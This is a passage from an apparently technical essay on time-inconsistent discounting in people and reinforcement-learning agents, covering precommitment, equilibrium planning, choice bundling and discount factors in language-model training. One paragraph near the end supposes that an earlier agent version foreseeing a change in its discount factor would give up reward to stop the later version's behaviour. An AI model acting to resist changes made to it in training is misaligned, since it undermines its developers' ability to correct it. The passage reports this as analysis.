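To see how this might work, suppose that the agent gives today's preferences a weight of 1, yesterday's η, those of the day before η², and so on back to the first day. On day t, counting the first day as 0, the total weight on a component with discount factor γ is then

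1 + ηγ + (ηγ)² + … + (ηγ)^t

In the play-and-work example, η = 0 gives the agent that replans every day and never works. Any η up to 2/3 has the same result, because old preferences fade too quickly to outweigh the daily attraction of play. With η = 0.8, the agent plays for four days and then works for good, which is worth 2.91 by its first-day valuation. It breaks the original plan three times. The weights on play and work settle at a ratio of about 0.47, so an attractive enough day of play can still tempt the agent years later. Under the full repair, by contrast, the weight on play shrinks towards zero.

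Pitis also considers an agent that commits to its current plan for N steps and then plans again. If N is 2, the agent alternates between play and work and scores 2.09 by its first-day valuation. If N is 10, it plays one day in ten and scores 3.04.

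## How an agent can deal with its own later preferences

Pitis's agents avoid self-conflict by carrying their earlier weights forward. An agent with a sliding discount function weighs its options afresh at every choice, so it will not carry out some of its plans. Its possible responses depend on how well it predicts its own choices. A naive agent expects to keep to its present plan but makes a new one each time its preferences change. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly, so it can remove the options it would otherwise take, settle for the best plan that it will carry out, or treat each choice as a precedent for similar choices later.

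### Foresight at the cinema

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) compared naive and sophisticated agents with the same preferences. Both use beta-delta discounting with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so anything delayed counts for half, however long the delay. In their example, a cinema shows a mediocre film worth 3 units this Saturday and films worth 5, 8 and 13 on the next three Saturdays.

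In one version of the example, the agent has to write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The report brings the same later reward whichever Saturday the agent chooses. In the other version, the agent has a ticket for any one of the films. The table includes a time-consistent agent with β = 1 for comparison.

| Agent | Writes the report on | Film it misses | Uses the ticket on | Film it sees |
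|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time consistent | Saturday 1 | 3 | Saturday 4 | 13 |
| Naive | Saturday 4 | 13 | Saturday 3 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | Saturday 2 | 5 | Saturday 1 | 3 |

On the first Saturday, the naive agent compares missing a film worth 3 now with missing one worth 5 next week, which it values at only 2.5. It puts off the report, fully expecting to write it the following week. By then the comparison is 5 against 4, and a week later 8 against 6.5, so the agent keeps postponing until it has to miss the best film.

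The sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the deadline. It knows that on the third Saturday it would put the report off, since missing a film worth 8 now would seem worse than missing one worth 13 later. If it waited on the second Saturday, it would therefore miss the best film, which counts as 6.5 at that point, so it will write the report that day and miss the film worth 5 instead. Because it knows this, it can safely go to the cinema on the first Saturday.

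The same foresight makes it use the ticket badly. On the third Saturday it would see the film worth 8, because the last film counts as only 6.5. On the second Saturday it would therefore choose between 5 now and 8 later, which counts as 4, and it would use the ticket. On the first Saturday it therefore chooses between 3 now and 5 later, which counts as 2.5, and it sees the mediocre film. The naive agent does better because it skips the first two films, wrongly believing that it will wait for the last one.

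O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in problems of this kind a sophisticated agent never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences. The sophisticated agent expects less of its later self, so it finds waiting less attractive. They judge the results from a long-run view that gives all four Saturdays equal weight. By that standard, the sophisticated agent never does worse than the naive one when the cost is immediate, but it can do worse when the reward is immediate.

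Even a slight bias towards the present can lead to large losses. Suppose β is 0.9, each week of delay discounts a reward by a further 1%, and a reward of 10 units grows by 10% a week for 20 weeks, to about 67. A sophisticated agent knows that it would take the reward in week 19, and therefore in week 18, and so on back to the start, so it takes the 10 units immediately. A naive agent waits until week 19 and gets 61. If the 10 units are instead the effort needed for a chore, and that effort grows at the same rate, the naive agent postpones the chore until the deadline, when it takes 67 units, while the sophisticated agent does it immediately for 10.

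Foresight can also make an agent look more diligent than one with no bias. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. Saturday is best from the long-run point of view. A sophisticated student writes it on Friday because they foresee that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday. Promptness therefore doesn't show that an agent's preferences are consistent.

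### Removing the later option

A sophisticated agent has a reason to precommit, that is, to act now to remove or penalise a choice it expects to want later. On the first Saturday, the agent with the ticket values the last film at 6.5 and the mediocre one at 3. It would therefore give up as much as 3.5 units to exchange its ticket for one valid only on the last Saturday. The naive agent would give up nothing for the exchange, since it expects to wait for that film anyway.

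How much the agent would give up to restrict its later choice also depends on when it gets the offer. The hyperbolic agent that would give up half a unit on Sunday to have Thursday's 10 units withdrawn would give up nothing for this on Wednesday, and after that it would give up some reward to keep the 10 units available.

People do seem to commit themselves in advance. Ainslie cites studies in which people bought tempting foods in small packages although large ones were much cheaper per item, and set themselves deadlines for term papers and unpleasant medical tests. O'Donoghue and Rabin regard such behaviour as evidence of sophistication, but they also point to people who repeatedly fail to diet or quit smoking and still predict they will have the willpower tomorrow. They think most people show elements of both sophistication and naivety.

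Binding oneself also has a drawback, because the agent can't return to an option it has removed if circumstances change. Suppose the 15 units have a chance p of never arriving, and the agent will find out by Thursday. On Sunday, committing to the 15 units is worth 2.5 × (1 − p), while leaving the choice open is worth 2, since the agent will take the 10 units whether or not the 15 are coming. Committing is worthwhile only if p is below 20%.

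Often no suitable commitment device exists. Ainslie (2016), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Habit*, lists other ways to head off a temptation, such as looking away from it, stopping an appetite before it grows, or relying on family and friends. He thinks all of them have serious limits. Attention is hard to divert for long, and other people have their own aims.

### The best plan the agent will follow

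Strotz considered what people should do if they foresee that their preferences will change and cannot bind themselves to a plan. He proposed "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan among those they will actually carry out. In 1968, Robert Pollak developed the idea, and Phelps and Pollak applied it to saving across generations, where each generation decides how much to save while allowing for what its successors will do.

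This approach treats the agent at each moment as a separate player that controls only the present action. The sophisticated agent at the cinema followed this kind of plan. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with arbitrary weights, in which an agent can take 4 units immediately or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take either 3 units at the second step, or 1 at the second step and 3 at the third.

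At the start, the agent gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. Taking the 4 units is worth 8 to it, while continuing to the end would be worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. But at the second step its weights on the last two steps are 3 and 1, so it will take the 3 units there, worth 9, rather than continue to the end, worth 6. Continuing is therefore worth only 5 by the agent's initial weights, and it should take the 4 units.

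A plan is an equilibrium if, at every step and after every possible history, the agent could not do better, judged by its weights at that step, by changing only its present action. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium. When a task has a last step, the agent can find one by working backwards from it. This method is unavailable in an endless task, and some infinite games have no such equilibrium.

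Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent that knows its own future discount weights has at least one equilibrium plan, even in an endless task. They assume that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the discounted value of everything after step t shrinks to zero as t grows.

Their proof starts with shortened versions of the task. If no rewards arrive after step 100, reasoning backward from that step gives an equilibrium plan, and the same is true for cut-offs at 101, 102 and so on. Because the number of possible actions is finite, infinitely many of these plans must be identical at the first step. Infinitely many of those must also be identical at the second step, and continuing this way defines a plan for the whole endless task.

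Suppose that changing one action in this limiting plan would benefit the agent at that step by some fixed amount. If the cut-off is late enough, the ignored rewards are worth less than that amount, so the same change would also improve the equilibrium plan for the shortened task. But no such change can improve an equilibrium plan, so the limiting plan is also an equilibrium. Hyperbolic weights whose sum is infinite meet the third assumption only if the rewards shrink over time.

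Equilibrium planning gets the agent with the two-step window to collect a reward. When it planned naively, it waited forever while the reward on offer rose from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4. The agent has exactly two equilibrium plans, which are to collect at odd-numbered steps and wait at even ones, or to collect at even-numbered steps and wait at odd ones. Under the second plan, it waits once and then takes the 2/3, which loses nothing by its initial weights. It stops there because it predicts that if it moved on, it would wait again at step three, and the next reward would fall outside its window.

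The first plan gives it only 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter note that different equilibria can have different values, and that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to how an agent's successive selves would settle on one. They see this as another reason to give an agent time-consistent weights.

### Ten choices taken together

If a sophisticated hyperbolic agent faces the choice once and can't remove the 10-unit option, it expects to take the 10 units, and having an equilibrium plan does not make it wait for the 15. Ainslie expects agents to be more patient when they choose for a whole series of similar occasions at once, which he calls bundling, and his explanation of willpower relies on this.

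Suppose that every three days, starting now, an agent with k = 1 is offered 10 units immediately or 15 units a day later. It must take either the smaller reward every time or the larger one every time.

| Number of choices in the bundle | Always the smaller reward | Always the larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 12.50 | 10.50 |
| 5 | 15.70 | 14.81 |
| 9 | 17.70 | 17.67 |
| 10 | 18.06 | 18.19 |

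Under the hyperbolic curve, the 10 units are worth 2.5 more than the 15 in the immediate choice. In every later choice the 15 are worth more, by 0.5 in the choice three days away and by less after that. It takes ten choices for these small advantages to add up to more than 2.5, and the agent then prefers to wait every time, by about 0.13 units.

Under exponential discounting, bundling choices together does not change which reward the agent prefers. With γ = 0.6, the discounted value of the larger reward is 90% of the smaller one's in every pair, so the same ratio holds for any sum of pairs. Over ten choices, the smaller rewards total 12.8 units and the larger ones total 11.5.

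Ainslie argues that the beta-delta formula predicts bundling so weakly that the formula almost contradicts it. He compares two curves that both give a value of 1 to a reward of 10 units ten days away. A series of ten such rewards, ten days apart, is worth 3.08 on the hyperbolic curve but only 1.11 on the exponential one, because the rewards after the first have almost no value on the exponential curve.

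That comparison depends on a steep δ. The beta-delta agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 takes the 10 units in a single choice, but when it decides two such choices together it prefers the 15, with a total discounted value of 16.3 against 15.1. Ainslie accepts that bundling works in such cases, but he thinks that a high δ is a learned form of patience, which a theory of self-control should explain rather than assume. Evidence of bundling therefore counts against exponential discounting, but it does not by itself show that the curve is a true hyperbola.

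The agent can also get around the bundle by making an exception for the current choice. The hyperbolic agent most prefers to take the 10 units now and the 15 on each of the nine later occasions, a plan worth 20.7. If it can choose separately each time, it will make the same plan at the next choice and take the 10 units again. Something therefore has to rule out the exception, and in most experiments the experimenter does this.

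### Bundling in rats and people

In 2003, Ainslie and John Monterosso tested bundling in rats by having them choose between a small, early amount of sugar water and a larger, later one. They set the amounts so that each rat was nearly indifferent between the two. The rats chose the larger reward more often when one choice fixed the next three trials than when they chose trial by trial. Ainslie thinks this rules out cultural norms or advanced reasoning as the source of the effect.

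In a 2001 experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, students faced five choices, several days apart, between a smaller amount of money sooner and a larger amount later. Many more chose the larger amounts when they had to decide all five at once than when they expected to decide each separately. The same happened with slices of pizza. Another group expected separate choices but also read that their present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time". Their patience fell between that of the other two groups.

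Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues used a similar design in 2010, with four choices two weeks apart, and found that both forced and suggested bundling made smokers more patient. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* reports a positive effect in three of the four bundling experiments it covered.

Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, criticise both of these human studies. Kirby and Guastello never asked subjects to make the later choices they had announced, and their suggestion revealed the hypothesis being tested. Hofmeyr's procedure based later offers on earlier answers, which can give people a reason to misstate their preferences. Neither study accounted for an extra dollar being worth less to someone who is already receiving more.

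In their own experiment, 230 students chose between a real payment of $10 to $300 on an early date and a larger one 28 days later. Some students faced single choices. Others saw two or three such choices side by side, spaced 35 days apart, and either answered each one freely or had to give the same answer to all.

The researchers estimated that an exponential curve described 29.5% of single choices better than a hyperbolic one did, compared with 73.7% of choices in series. The share was higher for series of three than for series of two. But the estimated discount rates rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. The students' answers thus became more like those of a consistent discounter, but without clear evidence of the greater patience that Ainslie's arithmetic predicts.

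Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, measured patience directly. They also addressed a flaw in the earlier experiments, where a bundle of several rewards contained more money than a single one. People discount large sums less steeply, so the larger total could have produced the effect. They kept the totals at $500 and $1,000 and divided them into one, three or nine instalments. They then adjusted the interval between instalments to find how long each of 252 people would wait for the larger total.

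An exponential discounter would accept the same interval in all three conditions. On a hyperbolic curve, someone who would wait at most one year for a single $1,000 should accept about a year and a half between three instalments and almost two and a half years between nine. Participants accepted longer intervals for bundles, especially with nine instalments. On average, the results were close to what each person's hyperbolic curve predicted, but they did not pass a formal test of equivalence. The payments were hypothetical, and the median participant finished the survey in just over six minutes.

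Bundling is closely connected with preference reversals. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, a study of cigarette smokers, explains that every pair after the first in a bundle has an extra delay added to both options, and that this delay makes the larger reward more attractive. Bundling experiments are therefore mostly static tests of how people value distant pairs. They do not show that someone who is free to make an exception today will decline to make it.

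### The present choice as a precedent

Ainslie explains that last step by proposing that people treat a present choice as a test case. A drinker who gives in tonight learns something about what they are likely to do tomorrow. If they see the connection, they stand to lose their expectation of a series of sober mornings. That prospective loss weighs against the drink and keeps the choices bundled without anyone enforcing it.

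George Ainslie compares the successive states of one person to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but loses if cheating becomes general. He calls the process intertemporal bargaining. When someone is trying to stay sober, each state wants long-term sobriety but would like to make an exception for itself. Later selves cannot punish an earlier one for lapsing and have no wish to, but a lapse makes further effort seem pointless because it suggests that later selves will probably lapse too.

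Ainslie illustrates this with a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. If an angel told her that she would smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she did now, she would have no reason to resist. The same would be true if the angel told her that she would never smoke again after today. Abstaining seems worth the effort only while her future smoking is uncertain and her present choice bears on it.

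The 10-against-15 example shows how strong the connection has to be. An agent that chooses the 15 units today gives up 2.5 units of present value. If this choice also raises the chance of choosing the 15 on each later occasion, the increase needed to make up for the loss is 95 percentage points in a series of ten choices and about 39 points in a series of 100. The increase is zero in both of the angel's scenarios.

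The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that a present choice may predict later ones without causing them, and Ainslie seems to have confused prediction with causation. If tonight's drink only reveals a weakness the drinker already has, refusing it will not make them stronger tomorrow. They would be giving up a pleasure to get good news about themselves, which is not a good reason to act.

Ainslie replies that evidence about a person's later choices also influences those choices, because the person will consult it when choosing tomorrow. A recovering alcoholic who has stayed sober until now has a credible prospect of long-term sobriety, and that prospect is a large part of the reason to refuse the next drink. Drinking tonight would damage the prospect and so weaken the motive to refuse a drink tomorrow. Ainslie and colleagues similarly describe a jogger who goes out in the rain because she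 believes that today's decision will affect her later ones, though not with certainty.

The reply works for an agent that remembers its choices and uses them to predict what it will do next, but not for the simple program with neither memory nor foresight, whose choice on Monday can't affect its choice on Thursday. It is also weaker for an agent that already knows its own dispositions perfectly, because another choice teaches it nothing about itself. Ainslie's account assumes that people predict themselves imperfectly.

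Past choices can affect later ones even for an agent with perfect foresight, if its plan refers to its own record. One such plan is to take the 15 units as long as it always has, but to take the 10 every time after a single lapse. In a series with no known end, this plan is an equilibrium for the agent with k = 1. While the record is clean, a lapse would replace a long run of larger rewards with smaller ones, and with ten or more choices ahead, that loss outweighs the immediate gain for the agent. After a lapse, the agent expects to take the 10 units later whatever it does now, so it takes them now as well.

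Taking the 10 units every time, regardless of the record, is also an equilibrium, so the same rewards and discount curve can support either a strong will or a weak one. If the series has a known last choice, only the weak will is an equilibrium. The agent would take the 10 units on the last occasion whatever its record, so it has no reason to protect that record on the occasion before. By the same reasoning, the rule fails on every earlier occasion, as it did for the agent with the cinema ticket.

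Precedents work best when the person can easily tell what counts as a lapse. Ainslie points out that there is a bright line between some drinking and none, but dieters have no such line because everybody has to eat. He cites figures suggesting that about half of alcoholics eventually stop, but only about 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off for long. The two problems differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

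He also describes drawbacks that an external commitment would not have. Someone who sees every small decision as a test case may become rigid and unable to enjoy the present. A person with a rule to defend has a motive to overlook breaches of it or invent exceptions. One serious lapse can lead to a binge because it damages confidence in the rule. The person may then stop trying to resist that temptation altogether to protect their resolve elsewhere.

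### Algorithms for general discount functions

Programs that learn with non-exponential discounting must also deal with later changes of preference, whether or not their designers considered them. The hyperbolic agent of Fedus and colleagues replans because it applies the same mixture of discount factors at every step. The continuous-time agent that Schultheis and colleagues built in 2022 instead commits to its first plan, because it rescales its original weights as it survives.

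Moghimi and colleagues extended this approach to deep learning with discrete time steps. In their formula, the value of an action at step t is the immediate reward plus d(t+1)/d(t) times the best value available at step t + 1. The agent never restarts the discount curve d at a later step, so it commits to its first plan without any outside device, as Sozou's learner does.

To implement this, the program learns values for several exponential discount factors, as the agent of Fedus and colleagues does. It then shifts the mixture towards the higher factors as the episode goes on, using Pitis's rule for keeping an agent's weights consistent. Every discount factor in the mixture is below 1, so the values stay finite in an endless task.

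Moghimi and colleagues compared this agent with the replanning version on 50 Atari games. Both used hyperbolic discounting and trained on 40 million frames, with three runs per game. The committed agent did better on 39 of the games, with an average improvement of about 40% and a median of 18%. It also did considerably better than a replanning agent that received the time as an input, so access to the time alone doesn't explain the result.

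Consistency may not be the whole explanation either. The committed agent becomes more patient as a game goes on, while the replanning agent stays very impatient about the next few steps. Atari scores count late points as much as early ones, which favours patience. The comparison with the time-aware agent does not separate the benefit of patience from the benefit of keeping to a plan.

In another test, an investor could pay for an early goal costing 100 or save for a later one costing 150. When the later goal was worth twice as much, the hyperbolic investor reached the early goal substantially more often than the exponential investor. This shows that two discount functions can lead to different plans. Moghimi and colleagues describe the result as capturing preference reversals, but it isn't a reversal by the definition used here, because the investor follows a single plan from the start.

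Ko and Huh's method can find either a committed plan or an equilibrium, depending on the discount function. It uses Pontryagin's principle, from control theory, instead of a value function. To select an action, the method adds the action's immediate reward to its effect on the agent's situation, weighting each change in the situation by how much it would alter discounted future rewards.

The method has two stages:

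1. The program trains a provisional policy by simulating many possible futures and adjusting the policy to raise the discounted total.
2. When it has to act, it simulates new futures from its present situation under the provisional policy and discounts them from the present moment. It measures how a small change in its situation would affect the total, averages the results and calculates the best present action.

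If the weights satisfy the rescaling condition, discounting from the present gives the same ranking as discounting from the start, and the program follows its first plan. If the weights slide, the program looks for an equilibrium by taking its later behaviour as given and choosing only the present action. The program's accuracy depends on how well the provisional policy predicts that later behaviour. Ko and Huh prove that the final policy is close to the exact one if the errors in both stages are small and some technical conditions hold.

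They tested the method on three problems with known solutions and measured the average distance from the correct action over ten training runs. In the first problem, an agent with an uncertain hazard rate had to steer towards a target, and the correct solution was to keep to the original plan. When the chance of survival fell fastest at the start, the method's error was 0.015, compared with 0.038 for its first stage alone and 0.25 for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

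The second problem involved an investor with a sliding hyperbolic discount function, who had to decide how much to spend and how to invest the rest. Here the target was an equilibrium. The method's error in spending was 0.0035, compared with 0.064 for the next-best method and 0.47 for PPO. In the third problem, the agent's k also changed over time. The target was again an equilibrium, and the method's errors were 0.006 to 0.007, while those of every other method were at least 0.1.

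These results show that a program can calculate an equilibrium accurately when it has a simulator through which it can trace the effects of small changes. The equilibrium may still be a poor outcome by the agent's initial preferences. Offered 10 units on Thursday or 15 on Friday, an equilibrium agent with k = 1 would expect to take the 10 and would then take it. It could do better if it could remove the 10-unit option in advance. In a long series of such choices, it could also use precedents, but only if the description of its situation included a record of its past choices.

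## Whether a fixed exponential discount rules out self-conflict in trained agents

Agents that discount hyperbolically need some way of dealing with their later preferences. An agent trained with a single γ seems to need none, because by Strotz's theorem the exponential is the one sliding discount function that never produces a reversal. If so, most agents that learn by reinforcement learning could not be in conflict with themselves over time. The argument for this immunity has four premises:

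1. The training objective discounts all rewards with one fixed γ.
2. A policy that is optimal for this objective at the start of a task is still optimal from every state the agent later reaches.
3. Training gives the agent an optimal policy.
4. At every moment, the agent ranks its options by their discounted reward, counted from that moment.

If all four premises are true, the agent will still rank its plan for Thursday best when Thursday comes, so it has no reason to abandon the plan or to bind itself in advance. But only premise 2 is a theorem. The others are claims about how engineers train agents and what the training produces.

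### Why an optimal plan stays optimal

Premise 2 is Richard Bellman's principle of optimality. Whatever an agent's first state and first decisions, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state those decisions led to (*Classical Policy Gradient*, 2019).

To prove it, suppose that a policy is optimal at the start and has a probability p of reaching a certain state after t steps. Suppose also that another way of acting from that state would earn g more units of discounted reward, counted from there. An agent could follow the original policy up to that state and then switch. Counted from the start, it would gain

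p × γ^t × g

This is more than zero, so the original policy was not optimal after all.

The proof depends on exponential discounting because every reward after the switch is multiplied by the same extra factor γ^t when discounted from the start. A plan that is better from the later state is therefore also better from the start. Hyperbolic weights recalculated from each new present moment have no such common factor.

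The proof covers only states that the agent might reach. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) distinguishes an optimal policy, which is best for a given starting point, from a uniformly optimal one, which is best for every starting point. If an agent always turns left at the first fork, its policy can be optimal and still specify bad choices for the road on the right. Most exact algorithms for such problems return uniformly optimal policies. But *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, raise its discounted reward for a given set of starting states. The resulting policy may not be optimal from other states.

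The proof also assumes that the agent can change what it does in one state without changing what it does in others. A neural network may be unable to do this. Suppose a program with γ = 0.8 sees the same camera image at the start and five steps later, and has to respond the same way both times. Pressing a button earns 3 units the first time and loses 6 the second time. At the start, pressing both times is worth 3 − 6 × 0.8⁵, or about 1.03, which is better than never pressing. When the image appears again, pressing loses 6 units and earns nothing, so the policy that was best at the start is no longer best.

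*Classical Policy Gradient* warns of this problem, especially when γ is small and the agent always starts from the same few states. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) go further, arguing that in tasks without an end, a program that cannot treat every state separately may have no optimal policy under discounting. One policy can be better from some states and another from others, and discounting provides no way to choose between them. They recommend maximising the average reward per step instead.

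The button example is not a preference reversal, however, because the agent's preferences stay the same. At the start, it most prefers to press the button the first time and leave it alone the second. When the image returns, it still prefers to leave the button alone, but the network cannot carry out the full plan.

### A planner that sees four steps ahead

Some programs choose by searching through possible futures, and they can look only a limited number of steps ahead. Suppose a planner with γ = 0.9 counts only rewards up to four steps away. It can have either 10 units at step 4 or 15 units at step 5. The table gives the value of each option at different times.

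| Current step | 10 units | 15 units, as the planner counts them | 15 units with unlimited look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.56 | 0 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 7.29 | 9.84 | 9.84 |
| 4 | 10 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

At the start, the planner intends to take the 10 units because the 15 units are more than four steps away, beyond its planning range. One step later, the 15 units come within range and it decides to wait for them. The program multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay, as an exponential discounter would, but it ignores rewards beyond its range, so its effective weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and then 0. These weights are not exponential, and the agent applies them afresh from each new step, so Strotz's theorem applies and the agent can reverse its preferences.

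Whether this is self-conflict depends on why the planner stops at four steps. A robot whose camera has a range of four steps first sees the 15 units at step 1, and it is right to change its plan because it has new information. But a program that has a complete map from the beginning and stops calculating after four steps learns nothing new about the rewards, so its reversal meets the definition of self-conflict in the weak form. At step 0 it would pay a trader up to 6.56 units to swap the right to the 15 units for the right to the 10. At step 1 it would pay up to 2.55 units to swap back.

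Like the agent with the two-step window, the planner switches to the later reward. Without the trader, this does no harm, because the planner ends up with the reward that unlimited look-ahead would have chosen from the start. It loses out only if it has already taken an irreversible step, such as entering a path that leads only to the 10 units.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls time inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. That explanation fits the four-step planner, which expects to take the 10 units, but not a sophisticated hyperbolic agent, which correctly predicts its later choice but would prefer a different one.

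*Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) observes that an agent with a moving horizon has to look beyond that horizon to predict its own decisions. To predict tomorrow's decision, it has to consider everything within tomorrow's horizon, which reaches one day further than today's, and each later decision adds another day. If the agent ignored distant rewards only to save calculation, it might as well count them directly, and the conflict disappears. But if it does not care about anything more than four steps away, it can only foresee that it will later care about something else.

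Engineers can avoid the reversal by adding an estimate of future value at the edge of the search. In the example, the correct estimate for waiting at step 4 is 13.5. Discounted back to step 0, that estimate is worth 8.86, the same value as with unlimited look-ahead.

They can also search further. Kim and Lee measure a cut-off by the share of the total discount weight that lies beyond it in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). The planner in the example ignores 59% of the weight. If it counted the present and the next 43 steps, it would ignore less than 1%. Kim and Lee's theoretical agent, AIQI, predicts its own reward over a limited number of steps and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. They prove that, with a distant enough cut-off and suitable other settings, its expected reward eventually stays as close to the optimum as the designer wishes. The proof assumes that the correct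 predictor is among those the agent considers.

These results support the immunity argument, as does Lattimore and Hutter's continuity theorem, which bounds the loss when discount weights are almost consistent. But they provide little support for a planner that ignores more than half of the total weight.

### Errors in what the agent learns

Premise 3 is rarely true of large neural networks. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas et al., 2020) found that the value estimates such networks learn do not match the true values. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.8 is two steps from the 10-unit reward and three steps from the 15-unit reward. The correct values are 6.4 and 7.68. If the network overestimates the first by 1.5 units, the agent heads for the 10-unit reward. A step later its estimates are correct, at 8 and 9.6, and it switches to the 15-unit reward.

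The agent switches only because it has misjudged how much reward each route will bring, though an observer might take the switch for a preference reversal. Accurate estimates would remove the switch, whereas a hyperbolic agent still reverses its preference even with accurate estimates. The two causes are harder to tell apart if the errors vary systematically with distance, because the agent then behaves as if it had a different discount function.

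*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports regular errors of this kind in a language model being trained to solve mathematical problems. PPO, the training method, uses a second network called a value model to estimate the expected reward after each token (a word or piece of a word). Developers often start the value model as a copy of a network trained to score finished answers, which gives low scores to unfinished ones. Early tokens therefore look more useful than they are, and training pushes the language model towards shorter answers.

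A second error came from λ, which controls how far a reward's effect spreads back through earlier estimates in one update. With λ = 0.95, the signal from a reward at the end of an answer has 0.6% of its strength 100 tokens earlier. This looks like steep discounting, although the objective had γ = 1. Yuan and colleagues trained the value model on finished answers beforehand and used λ = 1 for its estimates. The language model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 5.6 to 49.0. These repairs left the discount factor unchanged, which supports treating the bias as an error. Open-Reasoner-Zero, one of the systems that *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) surveys, also learned well with both γ and λ set to 1.

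Policy-gradient programs also often depart from the objective in how they apply γ. The exact update formula uses it twice. An inner discount applies to the rewards that follow each action, counted from that action, and an outer factor, γ^t, reduces the influence of states the agent reaches late in the task. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, pointed out that many programs leave out the outer factor, so their updates need not follow the gradient of the discounted objective. Wu, Shi and colleagues, in *Understanding Policy Gradient Algorithms*, cite this work when they list PPO and several other popular methods as "not estimating any gradient".

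Without the outer factor, late states count as much as early ones. In the button example, the program would compare a gain of 3 units with a loss of the full 6, and it would learn never to press. This policy is wrong for reward counted from the start, but it does not make the program rank the same rewards differently at different times.

Leaving out the outer factor matters much less if the policy can treat every state separately. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, proved that policies stored as tables still approach the best possible value if training can start in any state. For more general policies, they showed that the difference between the update directions with and without the factor, put on a common scale, shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. They also describe experiments in which PPO did better on some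 tasks without the factor, possibly because later experiences help the network learn to represent states.

### More than one discount factor

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that engineers who lower γ to stabilise training may not want the agent to discount at all. To allow for this difference, *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) uses separate symbols for the discount factor in the performance measure and the one used to learn values. If the two differ, the agent may give distant rewards less weight than its designers do. That is a conflict between the agent and its designers, not between the agent's own choices at different times.

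Engineers also choose γ by comparing results. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write small programs for graphics chips and improve them over several turns. The reward for each turn was its own score plus the scores of later turns, discounted by γ per turn. They compared γ = 0.4 with γ = 0.8 and chose 0.4 because it gave better results over eight turns. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) used γ = 1 for the same kind of task, with up to three turns. These settings determine how much credit an early draft gets for later improvements. Two models trained with different values of γ may disagree, but this isn't self-conflict because they are separate agents.

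Other methods change γ during training, as Moghimi and colleagues note. If γ rises from 0.6 to 0.8, an early version of the agent takes the 10 units, while the final version waits for the 15. If training ends before anyone uses the agent, this is only a difference between versions. But if the agent keeps learning while in use, its preference really does reverse, like that of a person whose patience changes with age. An early version that foresaw the change would have a reason to resist it. On Sunday, with γ = 0.6, it values Thursday's 10 units at 1.30 and Friday's 15 at 1.17, so it would give up to 0.13 units to stop the later version from waiting.

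A discount factor that depends on the state need not cause conflict. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of surviving a bridge crossing, which halves the value of everything beyond the bridge. The agent applies this factor whenever it makes a plan that includes the crossing. Once it is across, the factor drops out of all its remaining options equally, so their order stays the same.

A network can also contain several value estimates, each with its own discount factor γ, as in the Atari agents of Fedus and colleagues. The agent's choices stay consistent if it acts on only one of these estimates, but acting on a fixed mixture of them can produce real preference reversals. Reversals can also occur when different kinds of reward have different discount factors.

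Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models with a discounted reward for correct answers and an undiscounted reward for correct formatting. They multiplied the correctness reward by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. Suppose γ is 0.999 and the model has already used 500 reasoning tokens. It can now give an answer with a 90% chance of being correct, or one with a 50% chance that also earns 0.3 for formatting. If the model started discounting from this point, the values would be 0.9 and 0.8, and it would choose the first answer. Discounting from the beginning reduces the weight on correctness to 0.61, so the values are 0.55 and 0.60 and the second answer is better.

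The training formula avoids a reversal because K includes all the reasoning tokens since the beginning, and the model can see the tokens it has already written. An optimal policy keeps the original ranking, like Pitis's agent that remembers its earlier weights. A program that restarted the count at each step could reverse its preference even with the same γ throughout. Premise 1 therefore has to require one γ for every kind of reward, not just a γ that stays the same.

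### Language models usually train without discounting

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports that nearly all frameworks for language models use a discount factor of γ = 1, which means no discounting, and that researchers rarely try other values. The model typically gets a single reward at the end of an episode, for example for a correct answer. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-response token.

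*EPO* (2025) trained agents in the same way on multi-turn tasks, with γ = 1 and a final reward of 0 or 1. Lee and Ryu (2025) point out in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* that most convergence proofs for policy-gradient methods assume a γ below 1, so they do not cover this practice. Their paper analyzes the undiscounted case.

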